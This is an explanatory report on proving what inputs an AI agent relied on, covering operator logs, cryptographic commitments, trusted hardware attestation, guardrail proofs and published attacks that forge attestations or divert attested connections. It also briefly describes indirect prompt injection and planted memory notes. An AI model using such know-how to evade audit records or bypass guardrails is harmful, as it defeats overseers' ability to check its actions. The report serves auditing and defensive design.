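# Attesting which inputs an AI agent relied on when it acted

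## What would it take to prove what an agent acted on?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that gives it text, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move money. After an agent pays a bill or changes a file, someone may need to know what input the model had when it acted, including the instructions, documents and database results. That information usually comes from the operator, the party that runs the agent's software and could alter its inputs, outputs or logs. An overseer is anyone who wants to check the agent's conduct without trusting the operator, such as the agent's owner, an auditor, a regulator or the business on the other side of a deal. Researchers and companies have proposed several kinds of evidence for overseers, based on protected hardware, cryptographic signatures and public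 logs.

Suppose a manufacturer pays a software firm to run its purchasing agent. The agent reads an emailed invoice for €18,400 from a supplier, uses a tool to look up the supplier's bank account in a directory that a third company maintains, and sends the payment. Six weeks later the supplier writes that no money has come, and the receiving account turns out to belong to a stranger. The manufacturer wants to know what the agent had read when it paid, but only the software firm has a record.

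### How the context builds up

At each step, a model can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context, the text it is given. The context consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the agent), the user's request, retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the context grows in OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the old prompt and sends the whole, longer text back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and one user request can set off hundreds of calls.

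The agent handles the invoice in three rounds. The opening context contains the system prompt, the list of available tools, any stored notes on the supplier, the manufacturer's instruction to pay approved invoices, and the email. Given this context, the model produces a request to look up the account. The software adds that request and the directory's answer to the context, and the model then produces a payment order. After the software adds the bank's confirmation, the model writes a closing message. The manufacturer's question is about the context the model had when it produced the payment order, and the closing message does not help answer it.

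Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, put the loop in compact form. The model is a function, Core, that takes a transcript $h$ and returns an output $y$ together with a set of tool calls $(t, x)$, where $t$ names the tool and $x$ is what the agent sends it. A run leaves an execution trace

$$\tau = ((y^{(0)}, T^{(0)}), \ldots, (y^{(n)}, T^{(n)})),$$

in which $T^{(j)}$ lists every tool call at step $j$ with its result $r$. Anyone who holds the opening transcript and the trace can rebuild the context at any step by appending the pieces in order.

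In real agents, no single party writes the whole context. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the software on the user's machine supplies the tools and instructions, while OpenAI's server writes the system message and sets the order of the opening items, so a log kept on the user's machine may lack part of the prompt. The agent's configuration is also not enough to establish what was in the context on a given day. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the user's prompt is only a small part of what the model receives. Much of the rest comes from memory, which the agent now saves automatically, and from files that it loads only when a task needs them.

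A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item only the server can read. If the purchasing agent had already handled fifty invoices, the payment order might depend partly on an encrypted summary of them, and the appending rule would no longer recover the context.

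### Why the operator's log is weak evidence

Most agents keep a log, usually a simple text file, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) argues that commercial monitoring products, though tidier, have the same basic problem because they collect their data from inside the agent's own process or from the operator's infrastructure. The code that misbehaved may therefore have written the record, and a dishonest operator can rewrite entries before the owner sees them. Operators sometimes have a motive to do so. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise digital tokens or authorise salary payouts.

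Suppose an employee of the software firm swapped the account number on its way from the directory to the model. The firm's log would show that the directory returned the stranger's account, just as it would if the firm were honest and the directory were corrupt.

Figuera proposes a stricter specification. Neither the agent nor the operator should be able to forge the record, even with full control of the machine. The owner should be able to check it using public infrastructure and the owner's own keys, and to retrieve it after the agent is gone. Whoever stores the record should be unable to read it. The record should also come from a party that was present at the event and is separate from the agent. This last requirement departs most from current practice. In Figuera's own design, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for it. Figuera found no existing system that met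 the whole specification.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and nonces

Nearly all the proposals rely on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same invoice always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the amount flips about half the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second document that matches the original hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a document without disclosing its full text. Figuera's receipts contain hashes of what the agent sent and received, but not the texts themselves.

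A hash alone doesn't protect a log, because a firm that edits the log can hash the edited version too. Once the firm signs the hash, publishes it or gives it to someone else, the hash becomes a commitment that binds the firm to that version. If the software firm sends the manufacturer's auditor a hash of each step on the day of payment, the text it produces six weeks later will match only if it is the original.

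If the committed content is short or guessable, such as an amount, an auditor who holds its hash can hash every plausible value until one matches. The standard remedy is to commit to $H(s \,\|\, m)$, the hash of the message $m$ joined to a long random string $s$, and later disclose $s$ along with $m$. There is no similar remedy for a false entry, because a commitment fixes whatever the firm wrote that day, true or not. If an employee swaps the account number before the firm computes the hash, the firm commits to the wrong number.

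A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check that the signature fits that message. If the directory's owner signs each answer, the software firm cannot change the account number without invalidating the signature, and the owner cannot later disown the answer. The overseer must still know that the public key belongs to the directory's owner, and a valid signature does not show that the account number is correct.

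Recent announcements have cast doubt on some signature schemes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, and said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to those standards. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one used by Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Figuera's receipts are signed with Ed25519. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the stronger alternatives.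 Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that an algorithm's absence from the agency's recommended list does not make it insecure.

For records that must still be trusted years later, it seems wise to plan for Valsorda's reading, because anyone who can forge a signature can also backdate it. Receipts signed under the post-quantum standard ML-DSA would avoid the suspected weakness, and a hash that an outsider has held since before the break would still show whether the old data had been changed.

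A validly signed answer can still be out of date. If someone on the network recorded the directory's signed answer before the supplier changed banks in the spring, they could replay it in the autumn and it would pass the signature check. A nonce prevents this. The checker sends a fresh random number with the question, and the directory has to include that number in what it signs. The recording contains a different number, so the checker rejects it. However, a nonce protects only the party that picks it. An operator who wants to pass off an old answer can reuse the old number, so an overseer who distrusts the operator has to supply the nonce or take it from a public source of randomness. The nonce then shows that the answer came after the question, and a commitment deposited with a third party shows that the answer existed by a certain date.

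### Who might lie

The stranger's account could have entered the payment at several points, with a different party in control of each.

The operator can interfere in the most ways. Grigor and colleagues assume it may replace the model, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, or disclose only the runs that suit it.

Whoever sells access to the model may serve a different one. The best-documented cases involve unofficial resellers, not the companies that build the models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a named model) from three such resellers by comparing their responses with the known response patterns of candidate models, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints failed the check and three more deviated substantially. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the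 official service and about 37% through the resellers.

Fingerprinting is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof. It is also poorly suited to an overseer's questions about a single payment. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest endpoint that sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, and says that small fractions are both hard for an auditor to detect and the case that matters commercially. Even an audit that catches such an endpoint cannot show the manufacturer which model handled the invoice.

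Many agents reach their models through a router, a service that offers several providers behind one address. A router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read every prompt, response and tool result. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. A router could change the account number in the payment order after the model produced it, and the model provider's accurate records would then disagree with the bank's.

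*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 routers and caught 9 injecting malicious code and 17 using cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. The sample came from online marketplaces and public communities, so the rate among corporate gateways may well be lower. More generally, the paper found that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the agent's software and the model that would expose such tampering.

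That leaves the sources of the content. The directory's owner, or someone who has broken into the directory, can return a false account number, and a website can serve false content. Whoever writes a document can forge an invoice or hide instructions in it that the agent takes as commands (indirect prompt injection). *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) observes that an attacker can do the latter just by altering a document in the agent's knowledge base and waiting.

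No published scheme withstands all of these parties at once. Grigor and colleagues treat the operator as the adversary and assume that the model provider and the tools behave as specified, but Zhang and colleagues found that assumption unreliable among resellers. Figuera's scheme needs at least one of the services that the agent calls to be honest. Combining methods does not remove the problem. Grigor and colleagues prove that when separate proofs for the model and each tool are combined into one proof for the whole run, the guarantee covers only the adversaries that every component proof can withstand.

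### Five claims a record might support

"The record is verified" can mean several things, and it helps to keep them apart:

- Integrity: the record is unaltered since its author wrote it.
- Origin: each input came from the source named for it.
- Completeness: nothing else entered the context.
- Execution: the named model produced the action from these inputs.
- Reliance: a given input changed the action, so that without it the action would have been different or less likely.

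Integrity is the easiest to prove, because a timely commitment to the log is enough. But a log with integrity can still have been false from the start. Proving origin requires either evidence from the source itself, such as the directory's signature, or a witness to the exchange.

Completeness is harder because it is a claim about absence. Imagine that the email and the directory's answer both carry valid signatures and both give the right account, but that the agent's memory also held a planted note that the supplier had changed banks. Nothing in the two signatures points to the note. Chaining the log's entries together by their hashes would expose the removal of an entry, though not the absence of one that nobody made. Figuera concedes the corresponding gap for receipts, since an agent that never calls a participating service leaves none. A claim of completeness has to come from a point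 that everything passes through on its way to the model, which is one reason why some designs run the agent's software inside protected hardware. (Cryptographers also use "completeness" for the property that an honest proof always passes the check, and Grigor and colleagues use it that way.)

Running the model again on the recorded context is a poor test of whether it produced the original action, because, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) stresses, the same model can give different outputs on the same inputs. A different payment order on the second run would not prove that the operator had misreported the first, and an identical one would not rule out that another model, or a person, had written the original. Credentials that identify the running software are also insufficient, because they authenticate what Otsuka and colleagues call the container, not the content.

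Reliance differs in kind from the other four because it has to be estimated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build logs that capture an agent's inputs, its tool calls, and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. Software can copy an input into a log as it arrives, but influence never passes through the system as data that could be copied. If the email and the directory's answer had both given the stranger's account, a perfect record of the context would include both, but the manufacturer still could not tell from it which of them the payment order had depended on.

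## How does protected hardware prove what software handled the inputs?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, and a distant party checks that statement.

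The hardware only identifies the program; it does not check the invoice or the account number. But if the program's published code logs everything it sends to the model, an overseer who knows that exactly this program ran has reason to believe that the log is accurate and complete.

TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's older SGX technology protects selected parts of an application, in areas called enclaves (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets*). Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. A firm can move an existing agent into a protected virtual machine with few changes, but the overseer then has to trust more software. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments attached to a rented server.

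### Measuring the program

As the program loads, the TEE computes a hash of it, called the measurement. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements for a Nitro enclave. Three cover the software: the whole image file, the operating system kernel with its start-up files, and the application. The others cover the rented server's permissions role, its identity number, and the certificate of whoever signed the image. The build tool prints the software measurements when it creates the image, so the builder knows in advance what a genuine enclave should report. If the operator starts the enclave in debug mode, the measurements are all zeros and the attestation is useless.

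Larger systems measure themselves in stages. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a machine whose permanent start-up code measures the bootloader before running it. The bootloader then measures the kernel, which could measure an application.

Intel TDX has registers for measurements made after launch. Phala's *Attestation fields*, from a company that rents out TEEs, gives the rule for updating one of them:

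$$R_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA384}(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{SHA384}(\text{event})).$$

An event might be loading the configuration file that lists the application's components. Software can add an event but cannot set the register to a chosen value, so the final value is specific to that sequence of events. A verifier with the list of events can recompute that value.

The measurement normally doesn't cover anything the program reads after launch. If the purchasing agent fetches its system prompt from a file at that point, the software firm can rewrite the prompt without changing the measurement. The supplier's email and the agent's stored notes are unmeasured for the same reason.

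### Signing the measurement

On TDX, the protected virtual machine requests a report from the processor that contains the machine's measurements. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, an SGX enclave on the same host, called the quoting enclave, then confirms that the report came from that host and signs it with a private key, which a chain of certificates links to Intel. Intel calls the signed report a quote, and Intel's *Trust Domain at Runtime* notes that anyone can verify it anywhere.

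With Nitro, the attestation document comes from the hypervisor, the layer that divides a physical server among customers. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* traces the document's signature to AWS's own certificate authority. An overseer who accepts the document therefore trusts AWS, which also owns the machine, to measure the software honestly. With TDX, the overseer trusts the chipmaker to do this instead of the cloud company. Both proofs depend on the soundness of the hardware and the secrecy of its signing key.

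Old attestations are hard to verify. A Nitro enclave's certificate expires three hours after issue, according to AWS, which tells verifiers to check that every certificate is valid on the current date. If the supplier complains six weeks after the payment, the attestation would fail that check. Someone could verify it at the time and keep the result. Otherwise the auditor would have to check the certificate against the date of signing and would need independent evidence of that date, such as a hash that a third party has held since then. The data Intel publishes for checking quotes also expires, currently after 30 days, so an archive should probably include the version in force when the agent acted.

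### Who checks the attestation

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their document, RFC 9334, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. RFC 9334 is informational, not a standard, but other specifications and vendors use its vocabulary. The *attester* produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* appraises that evidence, and the *relying party* uses the verifier's result to make a decision. The verifier also needs an *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for the hardware and a *reference value provider* to state which measurements to expect.

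In the invoice case, the attester would be the TEE running the purchasing agent, and Intel would be the endorser. An audit firm could act as verifier for the manufacturer, which is the relying party. The bank could also be a relying party. RFC 9334 mentions a bank system that refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state.

One company may hold several roles. If the software firm ran the agent, published the expected measurement and also acted as verifier, the manufacturer would again have to take the firm's word. NEAR AI, which sells access to models in TEEs, says one reason it has Intel check its attestations is to keep the verifier separate from the operator.

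RFC 9334 describes two ways to get evidence to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier that it trusts. An overseer who expects a dispute would do better to have the raw evidence, because the signed result contains only the verifier's conclusion, and the evidence would need to be re-examined if someone later found a flaw in the verifier's method.

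Timing matters in both models. Many TEEs have no trustworthy clock, so the checker usually sends a nonce for the hardware to sign along with the measurement. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed values may be much older. For example, a TEE can put a new signature on a measurement it took at start-up months ago.

Checking whether two hashes match is simple, but knowing what the expected hash stands for is harder. *Remote Attestation*, by the AI company Cohere, describes one answer for its protected model service. Cohere publishes the source code and builds it reproducibly, so an outsider who compiles the same source gets the same measurement. It also signs each list of expected values and enters the signature in a public log. The customer or an independent expert still has to read the code. If nobody has, a matching measurement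 proves only that the unexamined program is the expected one.

### Giving the program its own signing key

An operator could try to cheat by showing a genuine attestation from one machine while producing the agent's records on another. Key binding prevents this. When the program starts, it generates a pair of keys inside the TEE and keeps the private key there. It puts the public key into a field of the attestation reserved for the program's own data, and the hardware signs the measurement and the public key together. Anyone who accepts the attestation can then treat signatures made with the private key as coming from the measured program, provided they have confirmed from the source code that the program never exports that key.

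A Nitro attestation has room for the key itself, because its user-data field holds up to 1,024 bytes. The corresponding TDX field, REPORTDATA, holds only 64. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft format for signed records of model calls, fills it with a single SHA-512 hash, which is exactly that long:

$$\text{REPORTDATA} = \text{SHA512}(\ell \,\|\, p \,\|\, v \,\|\, k_c \,\|\, k_s \,\|\, n \,\|\, e).$$

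Here $\ell$ is a label for the purpose, $p$ the platform, $v$ the protocol version, $k_c$ the public key for the encrypted connection, $k_s$ the public key for signing records, $n$ a nonce, and $e$ an optional hash of further evidence. The verifier receives these values separately, recomputes the hash and rejects the quote if the result differs. The draft also forbids any other use of the signing key, because a signature that the program made for another purpose might pass as a record of a model call.

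The same method works for encryption. Cohere's service binds an encryption key to the attestation, and the customer's software encrypts each request with that key. Only the attested environment can decrypt the request, so an intermediary like those Liu and colleagues tested could pass it on but not read it.

Key binding lets one attestation support many signatures, and Tsyrulnikov notes that programs typically obtain the attestation at start-up, not for each model call. A later signature shows that a key belonging to the attested program signed the record, but not that the call took place when the hardware made the attestation. A program can instead request a new attestation for every answer and place a hash of the exchange directly in it. This ties the hardware's signature to that exchange and removes the need for a long-lived signing key.

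Even a new attestation usually repeats the measurement taken at launch. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the running program, the measurement still matches the original code. Frequent attestation therefore gives better evidence of when something happened and what was said, but little additional evidence of whether the program was still behaving as written.

### Protecting the model as well as the agent

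The agent's software usually runs on the main processor (CPU), while a large model runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Forough and colleagues point out that CPU-based TEEs can use a GPU but cannot protect the data in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential-computing mode that extends protection to the model's weights and the text the model is processing.

The GPU needs its own attestation. In Cohere's service, the GPU evidence includes measurements of the firmware and driver, and confirms that debugging is off and confidential mode is on. For deployments on AMD processors, the customer's software checks the CPU evidence and sends the GPU evidence to an NVIDIA service, which compares it with NVIDIA's own reference values. The customer therefore depends on both AMD and NVIDIA. Tsyrulnikov's draft covers only the CPU side, and it forbids anyone to present one of its receipts as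 proof that the GPU was in confidential mode.

Which hardware needs to be attested depends on what the overseer wants to know. The purchasing agent's software assembles the context on a CPU, so CPU attestation can support a claim about what it sent to the model. Showing that a particular model received this text and produced the payment order also requires evidence from the hardware that ran the model. If the agent calls a model over the internet, an attestation of the agent's own machine provides no evidence about the computers running the model.

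### Proof-of-Guardrail

A software firm may not want to publish its agent, since the prompts may be the valuable part of its product, but a verifier can learn little from the measurement of a program it can't inspect. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by separating a public part of the software from a private one. The public part includes a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules. The aim is to let users confirm that a developer runs the guardrail it advertises.

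The guardrail sits inside a public wrapper program, $f$, which the TEE loads and measures. The wrapper then takes in the developer's private agent as secret data and controls everything that goes into or out of it. For each user instruction $x$, the system works as follows:

1. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response $r$.
2. It computes the commitment $d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$.
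3. It asks the hardware for an attestation that contains both $d$ and the wrapper's measurement $m$.
4. The user receives the response and the attestation, checks the signature, compares $m$ with the measurement of the published wrapper, and recomputes $d$.

The user can do all this offline and never sees the private agent.

Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a Nitro enclave. The agent's only connection to a language model was a small server inside the enclave, and the server applied the guardrail to whatever passed through. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a tool that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web.

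They then simulated tampering by altering a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, for the expected reason: a wrong measurement, an invalid signature or a mismatched hash. This is good evidence that the software performs its checks correctly. It is weaker evidence that the system would withstand a capable attacker, because the trials did not include attempts to break into the enclave or exploit a bug in the wrapper.

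The enclave slowed the agent by 25 to 38%, mainly because of encryption and the extra network relays:

| Task | In the enclave | Outside | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to a ToxicChat prompt | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Response to a FacTool-KBQA question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

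The percentages are rough because response times varied widely within each condition. Producing an attestation took about 98 ms more, and checking it took 5 ms. That is negligible for a single payment, but an agent that attested each of 300 model calls would spend about half a minute on attestations.

The rented server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that could run OpenClaw without a TEE. That is roughly $140 a month instead of $8. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to keep its whole software environment in memory, including an operating system kernel. The ratio would presumably be smaller for an agent that needs a large server anyway.

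Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof that the agent is safe, or advertising it that way. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81% of the false statements. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail until they find harmful answers that pass. Because the hardware does not measure the private agent, a flaw in the wrapper could also let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest limiting the private part of the agent to prompts and other material that cannot execute.

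The commitment covers few of the agent's inputs. In the invoice case, $x$ would be the manufacturer's instruction to pay approved invoices and $r$ the agent's closing message. The hash would omit the email, the directory's answer, the stored notes and the system prompt. The software firm could change its secret prompt between two payments, and neither $m$ nor $d$ would reveal the change. In a version that Jin and colleagues demonstrated on the messaging service Telegram, the hash omits even the user's instruction, so the attestation does not establish which question the agent was answering.

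The design could record much more, because the wrapper already handles every request to the model and could hash each one in full. Since the agent has no other path to the model, those hashes would also support a claim that the record of requests leaving the enclave is complete. They would not show that the directory's answer was genuine. For that, Jin and colleagues mention that the wrapper can verify the outside service's identity over an encrypted connection. Their experiments also used external services for every model call, and they leave the verifier to decide whether to trust those services.

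### What commercial services attest

Protected hardware is already sold commercially. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it, for all uses and not just AI. Several companies now sell access to language models running in TEEs, mostly to customers who want to keep their prompts private. Their attestations help an overseer only to the extent that they also identify what the model received.

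Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted attests the environment. Software on the customer's side checks the evidence before each session and refuses to connect if the measurements differ from the approved ones. Every response comes with a certificate that covers the policy, the CPU, the GPU and the software. Cohere's documentation does not describe a hash of the customer's request in that certificate. The manufacturer could use the certificate to establish what kind of system answered the purchasing agent, but not which text that system received.

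Phala's customers send requests to a gateway that runs in a TEE, and the gateway issues a signed receipt for each response. According to Phala's *Verify signature*, the receipt contains hashes of the exact bytes of the request and the response, signed with a key bound to the gateway's attestation. Phala's *Receipts and sessions* explains that the receipt does not contain the text of the prompt. According to Phala, the receipt also records whether the gateway verified the protected server that ran the model, and the gateway does not forward the request if that check fails.

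To benefit from this, customers have to check the gateway's attestation and receipts, since an ordinary program can send requests without doing so. The evidence about the model's server also varies by provider. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests such services daily, showed some models with no GPU evidence in May 2026.

Of these services, Phala's comes closest to attesting the inputs of a particular action. Suppose the purchasing agent had used it and, like Codex, had sent the whole accumulated context with each call. The receipt for the call that produced the payment order would then cover the system prompt, the email, the directory's output and any stored notes. The software firm would give the manufacturer the text of the request, and the manufacturer would hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If the firm had edited its log afterwards,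 or left out a planted note about new bank details, the hashes would differ.

The manufacturer should collect these receipts as the agent works. Phala releases a receipt only to someone with the credential used to make the request, which in this case would be the software firm.

Phala states that an agent's tools, browser automation and MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools and data) are outside the protected boundary. So if someone swapped an account number before the request reached the gateway, the receipt would cover the swapped number, as any commitment would. The receipt also would not show whether the agent's software passed the model's payment order to the bank unchanged, so the manufacturer would need to compare the model's response with the bank's records.

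Forough and colleagues conclude that the hardware is mature enough for targeted uses, but that no established framework yet protects an agent from end to end. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that encloses more of the system, with the agent's software, the model and third-party applications in separate virtual machines on one device, each with its own attestation. This added less than 5.15% to the running time, but the researchers had to use a prototype board because no commercial hardware supported the Arm design they chose. They aimed to protect each company's code and data from the others, and the attestations do not record what the agent read. The user's instructions still arrive through an ordinary app outside the protected machines.

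## How far can the attestation itself be trusted?

An attestation is good evidence about an agent's inputs only if several other things are true, and its signature establishes none of them:

- The hardware measures programs correctly and isolates their memory.
- Nobody has stolen the key that signs attestations, or the maker's keys that vouch for it.
- The machine's firmware is current.
- The published reference measurement belongs to the program the overseer has in mind.
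- That program has no bug that would let an attacker take it over.
- The encrypted connection to the program ends inside the attested TEE, not at some other machine.

Tsyrulnikov's draft format for signed records of model calls depends on similar assumptions, and under the draft, no guarantee about the TEE holds if the hardware fails. An overseer can reduce the risk of bugs and false reference measurements by having experts read and rebuild the code. The hardware, its keys, its firmware and the connection are harder to check remotely, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers found ways to defeat each of them.

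### Attacks by someone who can open the machine

A server TEE encrypts its memory, so a person who opens the machine should see only scrambled data. Four published attacks defeat this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. In autumn 2025, SecurityWeek covered the first in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the Belgian university KU Leuven announced the second, Battering RAM. Weeks later, the WireTap team extended its work to the memory in current servers (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented the fourth attack in September 2026.

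| Attack | Published | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | under $1,000 | Forged SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 | under €50 | Access to protected data |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX attestations; signing keys stolen from an AMD virtual machine |
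| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Forged TDX attestations |

All four attacks need physical access to the server, and TEE.fail and DDRop also need control of its system software. An operator with its own servers has both. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, though Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the price of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000.

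The weakness comes from a trade-off between security and memory size. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but covered only 512 MB. To cover up to 1 TB in the server versions, Intel dropped some guarantees, including freshness, the processor's ability to tell whether it is reading the latest data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

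For an overseer, forged attestations matter more than leaked data. Chuang and colleagues stole the key from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date, so a verifier following the normal procedure would have accepted the forgeries. They also tested dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TEEs. A language-model application passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running with no protection, because the researchers could present an attestation from a different computer. A signed receipt from such a system would prove nothing about what the model received, since verifiers trust the receipt's signing key because of the attestation.

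DDRop is closest to what a dishonest operator would want. De Meulemeester and colleagues made a virtual machine containing a backdoor report the measurement of a legitimate one, and the hardware signed that false measurement. The firm running the purchasing agent could use this attack to show the manufacturer the measurement of an audited program while running one that left entries out of its log. TDX has an optional, stronger form of memory protection, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers read other customers' memory only in the default mode. The stronger mode does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own machine.

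Intel and AMD do not take responsibility for defending against physical attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to withstand. Each position makes sense for different customers. Chuang and colleagues point out that the makers designed server TEEs for data centres and relied on the operator for physical security, but many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

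### Attacks through software alone

Some attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP work without opening the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that lets privileged software read a protected machine's data. AMD has assigned it CVE-2026-40671.

A maker can often fix flaws like these with new firmware. Because an attestation identifies the firmware version, an overseer can then refuse machines that have not installed the fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that this check can fail on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives each attestation key from a secret in the chip combined with the firmware version, so an update normally brings a new key. The researchers extracted that secret using only software. A chip whose secret has leaked can appear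 updated and still be insecure.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A client often checks an attestation while it sets up an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. *Attested TLS* ties the attestation to the connection, so that the client can be sure its data goes to the TEE it has just checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that this link can fail. It combines two lines of work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, one on diversion attacks and one on relay attacks.

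*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses diversion, in which an attacker redirects a client's connection to the wrong machine. Some attested TLS protocols replace the certificate that normally identifies a server with attestation evidence. The client then learns what software the server runs but not which server it has reached, so an attacker can divert the connection to another machine running the same software without the client noticing.

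In a relay attack, the client receives genuine evidence from one machine while its connection ends at another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection when attestation happens during the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection. The methods used a nonce from the client, the server's public key, a value derived early in the connection, or a combination of these. The researchers tested them with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found all seven insecure. They argue that preventing relays requires a secret that only the two ends share, and they recommend attesting after the handshake instead.

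The attack requires the temporary private key used for the connection. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database NVD, describes an attacker who may be able to extract this key from Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that with a well-designed binding, such a leak would require a physical attack, but sets aside bugs in the protected software and unknown flaws in the TEE to reach this conclusion. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues maintain that the attack works without physical access, and add that poor random numbers could make a key predictable. An overseer probably shouldn't adopt Sakurai's exclusion, because a bug in the agent's own software is an obvious way for a key to leak.

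CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. In August 2026, Sardar and colleagues also listed these as vulnerable:

- Meta's Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp
- Contrast, from Edgeless Systems
- two software libraries from Privasys
- a demonstration project that an industry group on attestation had adopted

The industry group archived its project in July. In September, Privasys switched to performing attestation after the handshake. Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable that month, according to the researchers' analysis.

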